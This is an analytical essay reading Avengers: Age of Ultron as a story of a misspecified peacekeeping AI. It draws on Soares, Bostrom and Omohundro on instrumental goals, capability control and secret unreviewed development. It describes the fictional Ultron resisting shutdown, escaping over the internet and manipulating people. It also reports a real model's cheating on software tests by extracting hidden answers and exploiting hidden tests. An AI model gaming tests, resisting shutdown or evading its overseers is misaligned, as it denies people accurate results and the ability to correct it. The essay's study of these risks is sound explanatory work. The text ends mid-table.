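# Avengers: Age of Ultron as a Story of a Misspecified Peacekeeping AI

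## The film and the idea of a misspecified goal

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* is a 2015 American superhero film about an artificial intelligence (AI) that two scientists create to keep the peace but that sets out to exterminate humanity. Joss Whedon wrote and directed it for Marvel Studios. It is the sequel to his *The Avengers* (2012) and the eleventh film in the Marvel Cinematic Universe, a series of films that share characters and events. James Spader plays the AI, Ultron, and Robert Downey Jr. and Mark Ruffalo play the scientists, Tony Stark and Bruce Banner.

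The film had its premiere in Hollywood on April 13, 2015, opened in eleven territories on April 22 and reached American theaters on May 1. It took about $1.4 billion worldwide, which made it the fourth-highest-grossing film of its year. (Tallies differ slightly: the figure on The Numbers' *Avengers* page is $1,395,316,979, and others run as high as $1.405 billion.)

### Plot

The superhero team the Avengers raid a fortress in the fictional Eastern European country of Sokovia and recover a scepter once owned by the villain Loki. There they fight Pietro Maximoff, who moves at superhuman speed, and his twin sister Wanda, who can enter other people's minds. Stark and Banner discover an alien intelligence in the scepter's gem and, without telling their teammates, use it to complete Stark's Ultron program. Stark wants Ultron to be an AI that runs a global defense force and makes the Avengers unnecessary.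 Ultron wakes, concludes that saving the Earth means eradicating humanity, and attacks Stark's AI assistant, J.A.R.V.I.S., and then the Avengers.

Ultron escapes with the scepter, builds an army of robot bodies and recruits the twins, who blame Stark's weapons business for their parents' deaths. In Johannesburg he obtains vibranium, a rare metal. Wanda torments the Avengers with visions, and Banner, transformed into the Hulk, rampages through the city. In Seoul Ultron forces a scientist to make him a better body with the scepter's gem in it. Wanda reads his mind during the upload and sees the extinction he is planning, and the twins change sides.

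Steve Rogers (Captain America) and two teammates seize the body. J.A.R.V.I.S. has survived by hiding on the internet, and Stark and Banner load him into the body. The Avengers fight over this until Thor, the Norse god, helps bring the body to life as Vision, who joins them.

Ultron has meanwhile built a machine to lift a large part of Sokovia's capital into the sky and drop it, which would kill everyone on Earth. The Avengers evacuate civilians and fight his army, and Pietro dies shielding a teammate from gunfire. One of his drones makes the landmass fall, but Stark and Thor shatter it. Vision destroys the last of Ultron's bodies.

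### From Hank Pym to Tony Stark

The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced Ultron long before the film, in issues 54 and 55 of the comic book *The Avengers*, in the summer of 1968. In the comics, his maker is Hank Pym, a scientist and founding Avenger also known as Ant-Man, who bases the robot on his own brain patterns. The robot develops its own intelligence, rebels, hypnotizes Pym into forgetting it existed, and begins to rebuild itself, version after version.

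Whedon told reporters in Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster for ‘Avengers’* that, before he took the job on the first *Avengers*, he had said the second film had to have Ultron in it and that Ultron had to create the Vision. He was willing to leave out Pym. In July 2013, the day after he announced Ultron as the villain, he explained the omission in io9's *Joss Whedon*: "this is Marvel cinema, not Marvel comics." He would not say who would take Pym's place, but the teaser suggested Stark. White pointed out in *Joss Whedon Talks Ultron In The Avengers Sequel* that the teaser shows the helmet of Iron Man, Stark's superhero alter ego, slowly turning into Ultron's face.

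Whedon explained his reasons more fully in an April 2014 interview with the film magazine *Empire*, excerpted in The Mary Sue's *Joss Whedon Talks Changes To Ultron*. Edgar Wright was already developing a film about Ant-Man, and "Edgar had him first," which was enough to rule Pym out. But Whedon also thought that Ultron needed to be "the brainchild of the Avengers," and that Stark was the obvious member to create him. Banner was a plausible accomplice because he had once tested gamma radiation on himself, with terrible results, and a third scientist would have been too many. Whedon said the relationship between Stark and Ultron would be more interesting if Stark had once thought the whole thing was a great idea, and the disaster should be the heroes' responsibility without being simply their fault.

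Kevin Feige, who produced the film and ran Marvel Studios, gave the trade news site ICv2 a similar pair of reasons. He said that Wright had his own story to tell, and that after so many films the studio could look to characters it had already introduced who had the technology and the brains.

Whedon replaced Pym with Stark because of a colleague's claim on a character, a crowded cast and the drama between a maker and the thing he makes (he elsewhere called the story a new Frankenstein myth). He may have had thoughts about AI, but his reasons for the change had nothing to do with how one gives a machine a goal. The change still affects what a viewer can find in the story. Pym's robot begins as a copy of a mind, while Stark's Ultron begins with the job of protecting the world so that the Avengers can stop. A viewer can therefore ask whether somebody described that job badly.

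### Asking for the wrong thing

Goal misspecification means giving a system an objective that differs from what its makers want, so that pursuing it well produces a result they reject. People often do this to each other. A father who wants his daughter's bedroom tidy promises her a treat once there is nothing on the floor. She crams clothes, books and a half-eaten sandwich into the dresser and asks for the treat. She has done what he asked, but he wanted a tidy room, and the more she clears the floor this way, the messier the dresser gets.

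AI safety researchers worry about the same slip with a machine that is much better than a child at finding ways to comply. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), the text of a talk at Google, explains it with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot get it to stop. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping advanced AI in line with human aims, imagines the broom as a computer program. Mickey writes a scoring function. The program predicts the score that each of the broom's possible actions would lead to and picks an action with a high predicted score.

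He finds two mistakes in it. The first is that Mickey's score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The second, less obvious mistake is that the program maximizes its *expected* score, which gives a small chore no natural end. Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.999. One more bucket, in case there is a leak, might raise that to 0.9995. A person would decide the gain isn't worth a wet floor, but the score includes neither the floor nor any notion of "enough," so the broom fetches another bucket.

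Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the general form of the problem. Take a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them and *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Nothing holds them in place, and some extreme setting may buy a little more of whatever does count. If people happen to care about one of those neglected variables, the solution can be terrible by their lights while being excellent by the stated objective. (In the bedroom, the floor is in the objective and the dresser isn't.)

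A capable machine may satisfy a goal like this in a way that violates the intentions of those who set it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, an article prompted by the film, repeats his example. An AI asked to make a person smile might manipulate the facial nerves so that the face freezes in a permanent smile. If asked instead to make us happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. The second request is better because it names what we care about rather than an outward sign of it, but it still goes badly wrong.

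The magazine wrote that Bostrom "might call" Ultron's plan to save the world by eradicating humanity a perverse instantiation. The application to Ultron is the magazine's own, and nothing it quotes from Bostrom mentions the film.

An instrumental goal, such as survival, copying oneself or gaining resources, is one pursued because it helps with almost any final goal. A broom can't fill cauldrons once it is switched off, so a broom clever enough to foresee this has a reason to prevent it, even though nobody told it to stay on.

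Capability control means limiting what an AI can do, for example by denying it a network connection or a body. Bostrom told Popular Science that such limits could be useful early on, but he would not rely on them for long because a superintelligent machine might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out. He preferred to shape the machine's goals. One way is to have it work out what people value, or which actions they would have approved of, instead of following their instructions literally. He added that a machine could learn our values accurately and still not be motivated to pursue them.

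### Malice and misuse

A badly specified goal is easily confused with malice or misuse, which are other ways a powerful machine can do harm. A malicious machine hurts people on purpose because it hates them or resents its orders. A misused machine does just what its owner wants, but the owner wants something wicked. A daughter who wrecks her bedroom because she is furious with her father is malicious, while one whose neighbor pays her to hide a stolen watch in the dresser is being misused. The girl with the sandwich among her sweaters isn't angry at anyone or working for a villain, but her father still has a problem.

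Soares thinks the press worries too much about malice. He thinks journalists are confused when they imagine that an AI will reflect on its goals, find them foolish and rebel. A program only executes its instructions, he argues, and if it rewrites its own code, it does so because the original code led it to. In his telling, the broom pursues its objective too effectively rather than rebelling against Mickey. He thinks concerns of this sort deserve far more attention than the humanlike dangers usual in Hollywood blockbusters.

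He is nearly as impatient with the fear that the wrong people will build advanced AI first. He argues that, at present, even the right people would not know what to do with it. He imagines a box that accepts a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. He knows how he could use such a box to cause a random catastrophe, but not how he could use it to do good.

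This may not settle which problem should take priority, since a vandal could evidently use the box too. But the distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A lock keeps a thief away from the machine, but it doesn't help when a well-meaning owner asks the machine for the wrong thing.

Soares warns that a system that learns its goals in training may end up with a goal that closely tracks the intended one during training but departs from it in new circumstances. The makers may then have stated their aim quite well, while the machine pursues something else. Stark and Banner do not train Ultron in this sense, but they do complete him with an alien intelligence that neither of them wrote, so he may never have had their goal, however well or badly they worded it.

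Real AI systems also exploit the gap between a score and the work it is meant to measure. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reported on June 26 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on software tasks than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence such rates. Its definition of cheating also includes strategies that a task forbids, so it covers some plain rule-breaking as well as exploiting loopholes. OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its documentation for the model, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

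We don't need to suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol was angry at its testers, but it is much less clear that we can explain Ultron without anger. The synopsis on Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers* page begins "Good intentions wreak havoc" and describes an AI who vows to achieve "world peace" by mass extinction, which neatly summarizes a misspecified goal. But the synopsis also calls him a monster, and monsters usually have motives other than good intentions.

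The story can be read in two ways. In the misspecification reading, Ultron turns on humanity because his makers specified the goal of peace badly. In the rebellion reading, he does so out of anger at his maker, as in *Frankenstein*. Viewers could leave the theater with either reading, a muddle of both, or neither. How much of the idea of a misspecified goal is in the film, and how much of it reached viewers?

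## How Stark and Banner built Ultron in haste and in secret

Stark and Banner allowed themselves about three days to build Ultron and set its goal, told none of their teammates, and used an alien intelligence that neither of them understood. A badly worded goal does the most harm when nobody else can review it and the machine can act on it immediately. Stark and Banner created these conditions through a series of choices, most of which look small on their own.

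### Stark's fear

Stark finds the scepter in the Sokovian fortress of Baron Strucker, a leader of the terrorist organization Hydra. Before he can take it, Wanda Maximoff gives him a vision of his teammates dead or dying while the Chitauri, the aliens who attacked New York in the first *Avengers*, set out for Earth again in greater force. The dying Rogers asks him why he didn't do more. Wanda then lets Stark leave with the scepter because she expects his fear to make him ruin himself.

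Stark was already traumatized when Wanda Maximoff manipulated his fears. In *The Avengers*, he flew a nuclear missile through a portal toward the Chitauri fleet and barely got back. The fan-edited Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki traces the Iron Legion, his force of robotic armor, to the post-traumatic stress that followed. The Legion was meant to guard the world and let him retire. A character description relayed by Flickering Myth has him "still struggling with the emotional fallout" of the battle. Downey similarly said Stark had realized that making "all the suits in the world" did nothing for the trauma, and so had turned to preventing the problem with "a bouncer at our planet's rope."

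Stark had thought of Ultron before, and Banner remembers it as a fantasy, but the vision makes it urgent to Stark. He keeps the vision to himself while he works, so nobody can judge whether the urgency is reasonable. A colleague who knew that an enemy had just manipulated his mind might have asked him to wait. Stark describes what he saw much later, to Nick Fury, a former intelligence chief, when Ultron is already at large. Fury points out that Wanda was playing on his fears. Stark insists that she showed him something true, "the end of the path I started us on." The Strange Horizons review counts Wanda's manipulations as an external attack on the team. That seems right, though the attack works on Stark partly because he tells no one about it.

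### Three days with the scepter

Thor plans to take the scepter to Asgard, his home world. Stark asks for a few days to study it first, and Thor agrees to stay until the victory party. Thor's departure sets Stark's three-day deadline; Stark has no reason to think the aliens will arrive that soon.

Stark and Banner find what Stark calls a net of neurons in the gem. According to the fan-written TV Tropes page *Ultron*, it is a more powerful computational engine than even J.A.R.V.I.S., and it looks to Banner as though it is thinking. Stark wants it to direct the Iron Legion, which J.A.R.V.I.S. has so far run by remote control.

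The team already had some evidence of what the scepter could do. In the first film, Loki used it to take over people's minds, including their teammate Clint Barton's. Strucker then used it in experiments on people, which only the Maximoff twins survived. An engineer would want to know what a component with that history does by itself before putting it into a larger machine, but Stark and Banner only try to find out whether they can get it to work.

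It isn't clear what went into Ultron besides the gem. *Ultron*, Marvel's web page on the character, traces him to the gem and "Tony Stark's brain patterns," but no scene in the lab shows Stark recording his brain. An investigator would have trouble settling the matter because Ultron wipes the research when he leaves.

Banner doubts the plan, which he calls a very big "if," and notes that Stark is going for artificial intelligence without telling the team. Stark answers that they don't have time for a debate and that he doesn't want to hear the "man was not meant to meddle" medley. He sees "a suit of armor around the world." Banner says it sounds like a cold world, and Stark says he has seen colder.

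This is a good line, but it doesn't answer Banner. Stark's better argument is personal. He asks Banner to imagine relaxing on a beach in a world that doesn't need the Hulk, and Banner finds this hard to refuse because he dreads turning into the Hulk. In Reactor's retelling, Banner is "less sanguine" than Stark, especially about the secrecy, which Stark wants because he doesn't want to have the argument. Banner goes along with it. He is the project's only critic, but he is also one of its two builders and stands to gain from it, so he is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

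Stark could have learned something from the argument he avoided. Rogers would almost certainly have objected, since in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) he brought down a fleet of flying gunships designed to kill people before they could become a threat. Shmoop, a study guide, raises an objection he might have made, that even a flawless Ultron would have had to arrest people for things they hadn't done yet. Whether it would depends on what "peacekeeping" covers. Marvel describes robotic sentries that would take on "cataclysmic threats," and Stark's own example is an alien invasion, which would leave ordinary criminals to the police. But when Stark imagines a planet that aliens can't get into, Banner remarks that only people would be left to threaten it. Neither man asks what Ultron should do about them, and a third person in the room might have made them write down an answer.

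Keeping the project secret also made the deadline much harder to move. Stark could easily have asked Thor, a friend who was in the building, for another month, but he would have had to explain why he needed it.

### Left running during a party

Stark and Banner spend three days testing whether the gem's intelligence will work with Stark's program, without testing what Ultron would do if it did. The trials fail, and they still do not know why when they have to get ready for their guests. J.A.R.V.I.S. offers to keep trying variations and to let them know if anything happens, and they leave him to run the trials alone.

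Summaries of the film disagree about whether the work succeeded before Ultron woke. Shmoop credits J.A.R.V.I.S. with cracking the code. The Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki says that Ultron is "somehow already self-aware" although Stark's work had not got that far. The dialogue supports the wiki's account. J.A.R.V.I.S. tells Ultron that the trials were unsuccessful and that he isn't sure what triggered Ultron's awakening, and Stark later protests to the team that he and Banner weren't even close. The failed trials had reassured Stark, but they showed only that he couldn't predict what the system would do.

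J.A.R.V.I.S. has too many jobs that evening. He runs the trials, monitors them alone, and controls the Iron Legion robots upstairs. If he goes down, no one will be supervising the experiment or able to warn the Avengers, and anyone could take the robots. He also can't turn Ultron off. He finds that he can't get into the mainframe, says that Ultron is malfunctioning, and suggests that Ultron shut down for a moment. When he asks again to contact Stark, Ultron hushes him with "I'm here to help" and attacks.

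Stark and Banner skip two ordinary precautions: they leave no one in the lab during the trials, and they don't isolate the computer from the rest of the tower, the robots or the internet. On an isolated computer, Ultron would still have woken, but he would have been confined to it when they found him the next morning. Instead, he can use Stark's network to read the team's files and everything else online before anyone knows he exists.

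Ultron decides to eradicate humanity within minutes of waking up, which viewers may reasonably find abrupt. The speed of invention also bothered some viewers. The blogger Shamus (2015), in *The Avengers*, complained that people in the film can invent world-changing things in about the time it takes to heat up a snack.

The second complaint is easier to answer, at least for Ultron. Stark and Banner fail to create him in their three days, and an intelligence that already existed does the part they couldn't. His sudden conversion is possible because a program may get through a lot of thinking in a minute. Marvel credits Ultron with being able to reach every piece of data on Earth "with astonishing quickness," so he may have read a great deal between two of J.A.R.V.I.S.'s sentences. This explains the pace but not the conclusion, since someone who reads the whole internet quickly doesn't have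 to end up wanting everybody dead. If a machine can change its mind about humanity in a minute, its makers have to set limits on it before they switch it on, because they won't have time afterward.

### Ultron's escape

Ultron takes over the Iron Legion, puts himself into a half-built robot and walks in on the Avengers as their party winds down. He tells them his mission is "peace in our time," and drones burst through the wall. The Avengers destroy most of the robots, but one flies off with the scepter, and Ultron escapes through the internet. When Rogers hears afterward what happened to J.A.R.V.I.S., he reasons that Ultron attacked the first line of defense, which would have shut him down. Banner looks at the damage and thinks Ultron acted out of rage.

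Ultron operates from Strucker's abandoned base, gathering drones and enlisting the Maximoff twins. He buys vibranium from the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue by transferring billions into Klaue's accounts. He then uses the scepter to control the mind of the geneticist Helen Cho so that she will make him a better body from vibranium and synthetic tissue.

We can tell which of these acts serve instrumental goals by asking whether Ultron would still want the same things if he had a different final goal. If he had woken up wanting only to repel aliens, or to play chess, J.A.R.V.I.S. could still have stopped him by shutting him down. Each extra body would still protect him against losing the others, and money, rare metals and obedient helpers would still be useful. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot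 would do what Ultron does in the film: resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

According to the synopsis on the fan site Marvel Heroes Library, the Avengers must destroy every robot in Sokovia at the end of the film because Ultron can use any of them as a spare body.

Ultron's attempt to get the world's nuclear weapons is a harder case. Missiles give their owner power over anyone who might interfere, so machines with many different goals could use them. But Ultron seems to want them for the killing itself. In the same synopsis, he turns to his artificial meteor because he can't get the missiles. Very few final goals call for dropping a city on the Earth, so the machine in Sokovia is specific to his plan.

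Ultron's entrance at the party doesn't help him, so he can't be doing it to gain the means to his goals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that behaves well while it is weak and strikes only once nobody can stop it. Ultron instead introduces himself to the strongest people on the planet in a body made of spare parts, tells them roughly what he wants, and loses most of his robots. If he had kept quiet for a week, he might have had the vibranium before they knew he existed.

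A few things slow Ultron down, but Stark designed none of them for that purpose. J.A.R.V.I.S., still hiding on the network, keeps him away from the launch codes, as Stark discovers when he traces the interference to an internet hub in Oslo. After Ultron erases the digital records on Klaue, the Avengers use old paper ones to find him. Ultron couldn't erase the paper because it wasn't connected to a network, and the same kind of isolation was the argument for putting him on a disconnected computer.

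### What researchers were proposing

Researchers were already discussing precautions of this kind when the film came out. Bostrom recommended capability control for an AI's early period, which is when Stark left it out. Ultron has no human gatekeeper to trick. J.A.R.V.I.S. comes closest to that role, and Ultron stalls him for a few seconds by claiming to help.

Ultron's first minute suggests why limits might work at the start. He doesn't know what he is, and he asks where his body is. If any computer could have held him, a disconnected one would have done so then. But Bostrom wouldn't rely on such limits for long, and Ultron's behavior soon shows why. Within days he has talked the Maximoffs into joining him by telling them what they most want to hear. If Stark had kept him on a disconnected computer in the lab, Ultron might have tried the same thing on Banner, who badly wants to hear that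 the world will soon be safe without his help.

*Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014) proposes a more demanding plan, called the safe-AI scaffolding strategy. Developers would begin with heavily limited systems and prove mathematically that they are safe. They would then use those systems to help design slightly more powerful ones, prove the new systems safe before relying on them, and continue in small steps.

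A proof like this needs a precise statement of what the system must never do and a description of the system exact enough to reason about. Stark has no such statement. He could supply the description for J.A.R.V.I.S., whom he built up over years from a program that understood ordinary speech, but not for the gem. So Omohundro's plan gives Stark no safe way to use the gem, and he would have to do without it. He could have improved J.A.R.V.I.S. one proven step at a time instead, but that would have taken far longer than three days. That delay matters if you believe, as Stark does, that an alien army is on its way.

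### Stark's defense and Rogers's reply

Stark was right to be worried, because an invasion had already happened and he had seen the fleet behind it. A scene in the closing credits of *Age of Ultron* shows Thanos, the warlord who sent Loki to Earth, deciding to fetch the Infinity Stones himself. In *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), he collects all six and wipes out half of all living things. Raffaele Alberto Ventura, writing in *Philosophy Now*, grants that Stark's basic idea "seemed good enough," given the alien races, mad gods and devourers of worlds in Marvel's universe.

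When the team confronts him after the party, Stark reminds them of the wormhole over New York and asks how they were planning to beat what was behind it. Rogers says they would do it together, and when Stark says they would lose, Rogers says they would do that together too. His answer is stirring, but it isn't a plan, and Stark clearly has the stronger case on whether Earth needed a better defense. Stark also had years of good experience with J.A.R.V.I.S., who managed robots and much of his business without becoming hostile to people.

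The danger was a reason to build a defense, and perhaps to build one soon, but it doesn't explain why Stark had to finish before Thor went home, or why the people who had fought the first invasion beside him couldn't know about it. J.A.R.V.I.S. had a good record, but Stark had written that program himself, so its record was little evidence of how an alien mind in a jewel would behave.

Stark and Rogers argue again later, while hiding at Barton's farm. Rogers complains that Stark hid research that would affect the team. Stark answers that the research would have ended the team, and that this was the point: "Isn't that the why we fight? So we can end the fight?" Rogers replies, "Every time someone tries to win a war before it starts, innocent people die."

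Rogers's claim that innocent people die every time someone tries to win a war before it starts is too strong as a general rule. Coastal forts and early-warning radar also prepare for a war in advance, and many of them have hurt nobody. But Rogers is thinking of a weapon that acts on its own judgment before an enemy has done anything, and his own life gives him good evidence against that. His complaint about the team may be more important. Stark decided for all of them that their work should end, and for everyone else on Earth that a machine should take it over. Even if Ultron had worked perfectly, nobody but Stark and Banner would have had any say in it.

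Stark and Rogers never settle the matter. In *Avengers: Endgame* (2019), after Thanos has won, Stark reminds Rogers that he had wanted a suit of armor around the world, and Rogers answers that it didn't work out.

### Would more care have helped?

Thor tells Stark that he could have avoided all this by not playing with something he doesn't understand. Thor is right, but he is advising Stark to leave the gem alone, and Stark might ask what he should have done if he was going to use it anyway.

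More testing would probably not have saved Stark. The tests he and Banner ran all failed, and then Ultron woke up for no reason that J.A.R.V.I.S. could give. When nobody knows what wakes a system up, each further test may only give it another chance to wake. A person in the lab would at least have noticed. But Ultron overpowered J.A.R.V.I.S. before he could get a message to the party, even though J.A.R.V.I.S. is also a program and was already talking to him. A person across the room would have been too slow to stop Ultron, though one with a hand already on the plug might have been quick enough.

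Isolation looks better because it doesn't depend on understanding the gem. Whatever Ultron wanted, he couldn't have seized robots he had no connection to. But the gem could take over people's minds, and nobody could have told Stark whether cutting a network cable would affect it.

That leaves review, which would have helped because Rogers and Thor would most likely have said no, and Thor would have taken the scepter to Asgard. They could have made that decision without understanding the gem themselves, as long as they noticed that Stark and Banner didn't understand it.

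However, Stark and Banner later use the same gem in a second secret, hurried project, which creates the friendly Vision. If much the same carelessness can produce both Ultron and Vision, something else determined which one they got. The gem itself may have played a part. Even so, people who can't tell whether a new AI will be friendly have good reason to keep it off the internet until they find out.

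### The Sokovia Accords

The world's governments respond in *Captain America: Civil War* (2016). After another mission kills civilians, the American secretary of state brings the Avengers the Sokovia Accords, an agreement approved by 117 countries. The Avengers would no longer be a private organization and would act only when a United Nations panel decided they should. A woman whose son died in Sokovia has just confronted Stark, and he wants to sign. He had kept Ultron from his teammates, saying there was no time for a debate, but now tells them they need somebody to keep them in check. Rogers refuses because he doesn't trust the panel to judge where the team should and shouldn't go.

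The Sokovia Accords are named after the country where Ultron destroyed a city, but they have very little to do with how Stark and Banner built him. The Accords would let a panel decide when the Avengers go on missions, but the two men made Ultron at home, in a private laboratory, with a borrowed alien object. Under the terms the secretary of state describes, they could do so again without asking the panel. A rule aimed at Ultron would have to cover research. It might require Stark to tell somebody outside the project what he was building, and to keep it disconnected until that person was satisfied.

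Nobody in *Civil War* proposes extending the panel's authority over the Avengers to their laboratories, though the panel might eventually have taken an interest in them. Stark doesn't seem to have changed his habits much either. In *Spider-Man: Far From Home* (2019), he leaves a sixteen-year-old boy glasses containing an AI that commands a fleet of armed drones, and the boy nearly kills a classmate with it on a school trip.

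## How a goal of peace leads to extinction

Ultron is built to keep the peace but decides to kill everyone. He explains his reasoning in pieces, to different people over several days, and some of the pieces contradict each other. He starts by threatening a handful of superheroes and ends by promising a world in which only metal is alive.

### The mission

When Ultron wakes, J.A.R.V.I.S. tells him he is a global peacekeeping initiative that Stark designed. A moment later, Ultron repeats that he is a peacekeeping program and adds that he exists to help the Avengers. Then he says he doesn't get the mission and asks for a second to look into it.

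Stark had described the mission to Banner as "peace in our time," and Ultron adopts the phrase. It recalls the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, who agreed at Munich in September 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, then told a crowd in London that he believed it was "peace for our time." (People usually misquote him with "in," which is the wording of an Anglican prayer.) Germany invaded Poland eleven months later. A viewer who knows this will not expect much from Stark's peace, and may also notice that Chamberlain's "peace" meant only that Britain avoided a war that autumn, while the Czechs lost their border defenses.

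Ultron researches his mission by reading. PopMatters' *Deconstructing the Avengers*, an essay on the film's language, describes him going through all the available data on the Avengers to serve them, and breaking down under it. In TV Tropes' account he reads more widely, as a confused newborn with orders to bring world peace who discovers the record of human atrocities. The montage moves so fast that either description fits. Ultron starts to say that they can't mean something, stops, and says "oh, no." J.A.R.V.I.S. notices his distress.

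This moment may be the best evidence in the film for the misspecification reading. Ultron seems to follow his instructions to a conclusion that appalls him, and his first thought is that nobody could have meant it. He doesn't finish the sentence, so we have to guess at the conclusion. Calliq's student essay *Avengers Age of Ultron Vs Asimov* supplies a likely one, that apart from threats from space, the danger to human beings comes from human beings. Banner had said nearly the same thing to Stark in the lab, and Stark hadn't taken it up.

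### The Avengers' extinction

By the time Ultron walks in on the party, he is no longer distressed. The guests have been trying to lift Thor's hammer, which only a worthy person can do, and Ultron asks how they could be worthy when they are all killers. Shmoop grants that he has a point, though the people the Avengers kill are villains.

Ultron then tells the Avengers that they mean well but "didn't think it through." He argues that they want to protect the world without letting it change, and that humanity can't be saved unless it can evolve. He concludes that the only path to peace is "the Avengers' extinction."

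Even if the Avengers do hold humanity back, and killing them would let it change, Ultron gives no reason to think it would become more peaceful. "Extinction" is also an odd word for killing half a dozen people, and it may be a hint that he intends to kill more. He doesn't say that evening that he wants to eradicate humanity, though in most plot summaries he decides to do so as soon as he wakes. Either he has decided and is hiding it, or he hasn't decided yet.

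The publicity made Ultron's threat sound bigger. In July 2014, MovieViral described footage that Marvel had shown at San Diego Comic-Con, in which Ultron called the one path to peace "your extinction." The site's headline took him to mean the extinction of humanity. The extended trailer of November 2014 had the same words. AceShowbiz's *Ultron Unleashes His Army* quoted them under a warning that humans were in danger of extinction, while Bam Smack Pow's *Extended Avengers* (2014) said he was threatening the Avengers. Both readings are defensible, because "your" could mean the people in the room or the whole species.

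In the finished film, Ultron says "the Avengers' extinction." TV Tropes gives that wording at the head of its page on the film, and Calliq's essay has it too. Fan pages copy from one another, and Calliq took the line from one, but Shmoop's scene summary also has Ultron proposing to make the Avengers extinct. The wording "your extinction," when quoted as Ultron's verdict on mankind, comes from an advertisement.

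Another of Ultron's lines changed in a similar way between the trailer and the film. In the final trailer, released in March 2015, he announces that he "was designed to save the world," and that when people look to the sky and see hope, he'll take that from them first, as Rappler reported. In the film he tells Natasha Romanoff, the Avenger known as Black Widow, that he was meant to be new and beautiful, and that the world would have looked to the sky and seen hope and mercy, so he mourns what he might have been instead of stating his purpose outright. Everyday Power's *25 Ultron Quotes for Fans of Marvel's The Avengers* includes the trailer's version, so a fan could easily remember a plain statement of purpose that isn't in the film's version of the speech.

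### What Ultron tells the twins

Ultron meets Wanda and Pietro Maximoff in a ruined church in Sokovia and tells them that everyone creates the thing they dread. He says men of peace create engines of war, invaders create avengers, and people create children, who will supplant them and help them end. When Wanda asks whether he has come to end the Avengers, he says he has come to save the world, "But also...yeah." Shmoop enjoys the line as a joke, and it is one, but in it Ultron also treats saving the world and killing the Avengers as two separate jobs. At the party, he had planned to bring about peace by killing them.

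Ultron comments on what peace means only once, in Johannesburg. Thor tells him that if he believes in peace, he should let the Avengers keep it, and Ultron replies that Thor is confusing peace with quiet. When Stark asks what the vibranium is for, Ultron offers to explain his evil plan but attacks them instead.

The twins learn of Ultron's plan in Seoul, when he starts to upload himself into the new body and Wanda can finally see into his mind. She sees something strike the Earth from space. She reminds him that he promised them a better world, and he insists that it will be better. She says he means when everyone is dead, and he starts to deny it.

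Sources differ on what he says next. Shmoop quotes him as promising that the human race "will have every opportunity to improve." Pietro asks what happens if it doesn't, and Ultron answers, "Ask Noah." *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* attributes the whole exchange to Ultron as one speech and has him say that the human race "had" every opportunity. The tense matters because "will have" implies that some people must survive the impact, while "had" suggests that the chance to improve may be over. Shmoop's version is more believable, because Pietro's question makes sense only if the opportunity is still to come.

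In the same speech, Ultron says there were more than a dozen extinction events before the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that when the Earth starts to settle, God throws a stone at it. He says there is no room for the weak, and that life will decide who they are. Shmoop summarizes his aim as wiping out nearly all of humanity in order to improve it. Ultron now expects catastrophe to bring progress, which is far from the goal of keeping the peace. A meteor strike favors animals that can survive it, whether or not they are peaceful. Crocodiles and sharks, for example, outlived the dinosaurs and are still predators.

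### The falling city

In Sokovia, Ultron shows his machine to Romanoff, his prisoner, because he has nobody else to show it to. He tells her that he thinks a lot about the purity of meteors, which end the world and let it start again, clean, for the new man to rebuild. He doesn't say who the new man is, but he may mean a hardy human survivor or himself, in the body that the Avengers have just taken from him.

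When Stark arrives, Ultron accuses him of stalling to protect the people. Stark answers that protecting them is the mission and asks whether Ultron has forgotten it. Ultron replies that he has gone beyond the mission and is free. As the ground begins to rise, Ultron tells Stark, "This is peace in my time," changing the "our" in Stark's phrase to "my" and claiming the peace for himself.

The damage depends on how high the city rises before it falls. Stark's new assistant program, F.R.I.D.A.Y., tells him that a fall from low down would kill thousands, while a fall from high enough would end human life everywhere. TV Tropes doubts that the city ever gets high enough. It assumes that the rock is one kilometer across, falls from no more than 18,000 feet and lands at about 370 meters per second. It compares this with the object that killed the dinosaurs, which was about 12 kilometers across and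 traveled at 20,000 meters per second. The energy of an impact grows with mass and with the square of speed, and mass grows with the cube of width, so the dinosaurs' rock had about 1,700 times the mass and 2,900 times the energy per ton, or some five million times the energy in all. TV Tropes gives the figure as three million. The site also notes that the Avengers interrupted Ultron, who wanted to drop the city from much higher.

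Ultron seems content with less than full extinction when he tells Thor that billions will still die if he drops the rock early. But once the Avengers have shut him out of the internet and Vision is fighting on their side, he promises that when the dust settles, the only thing living in this world "will be metal." An early drop would leave many people alive, and he doesn't explain how he would get from there to a planet of machines.

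### Scoring three policies

A machine with the goal of peace could sensibly conclude that it should kill everyone, depending on how someone turns "peace" into something the machine can measure. An example with invented numbers makes this easier to see.

Suppose a machine in a world of seven billion people must choose whether to do nothing, police the world with robots, or kill everyone. If it does nothing, an average year will bring five wars and 100,000 violent deaths. If it sends out the robots, an average year will bring one war and 20,000 violent deaths, 1,000 of them caused by the robots. If it kills everyone, seven billion people will die at once and no one will die afterward. The machine scores each policy over the next hundred years, and a lower score is better.

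| Policy | Wars per year afterward | Violent deaths in 100 years | People the machine kills | Wars per year, plus 1 for every million people the machine kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
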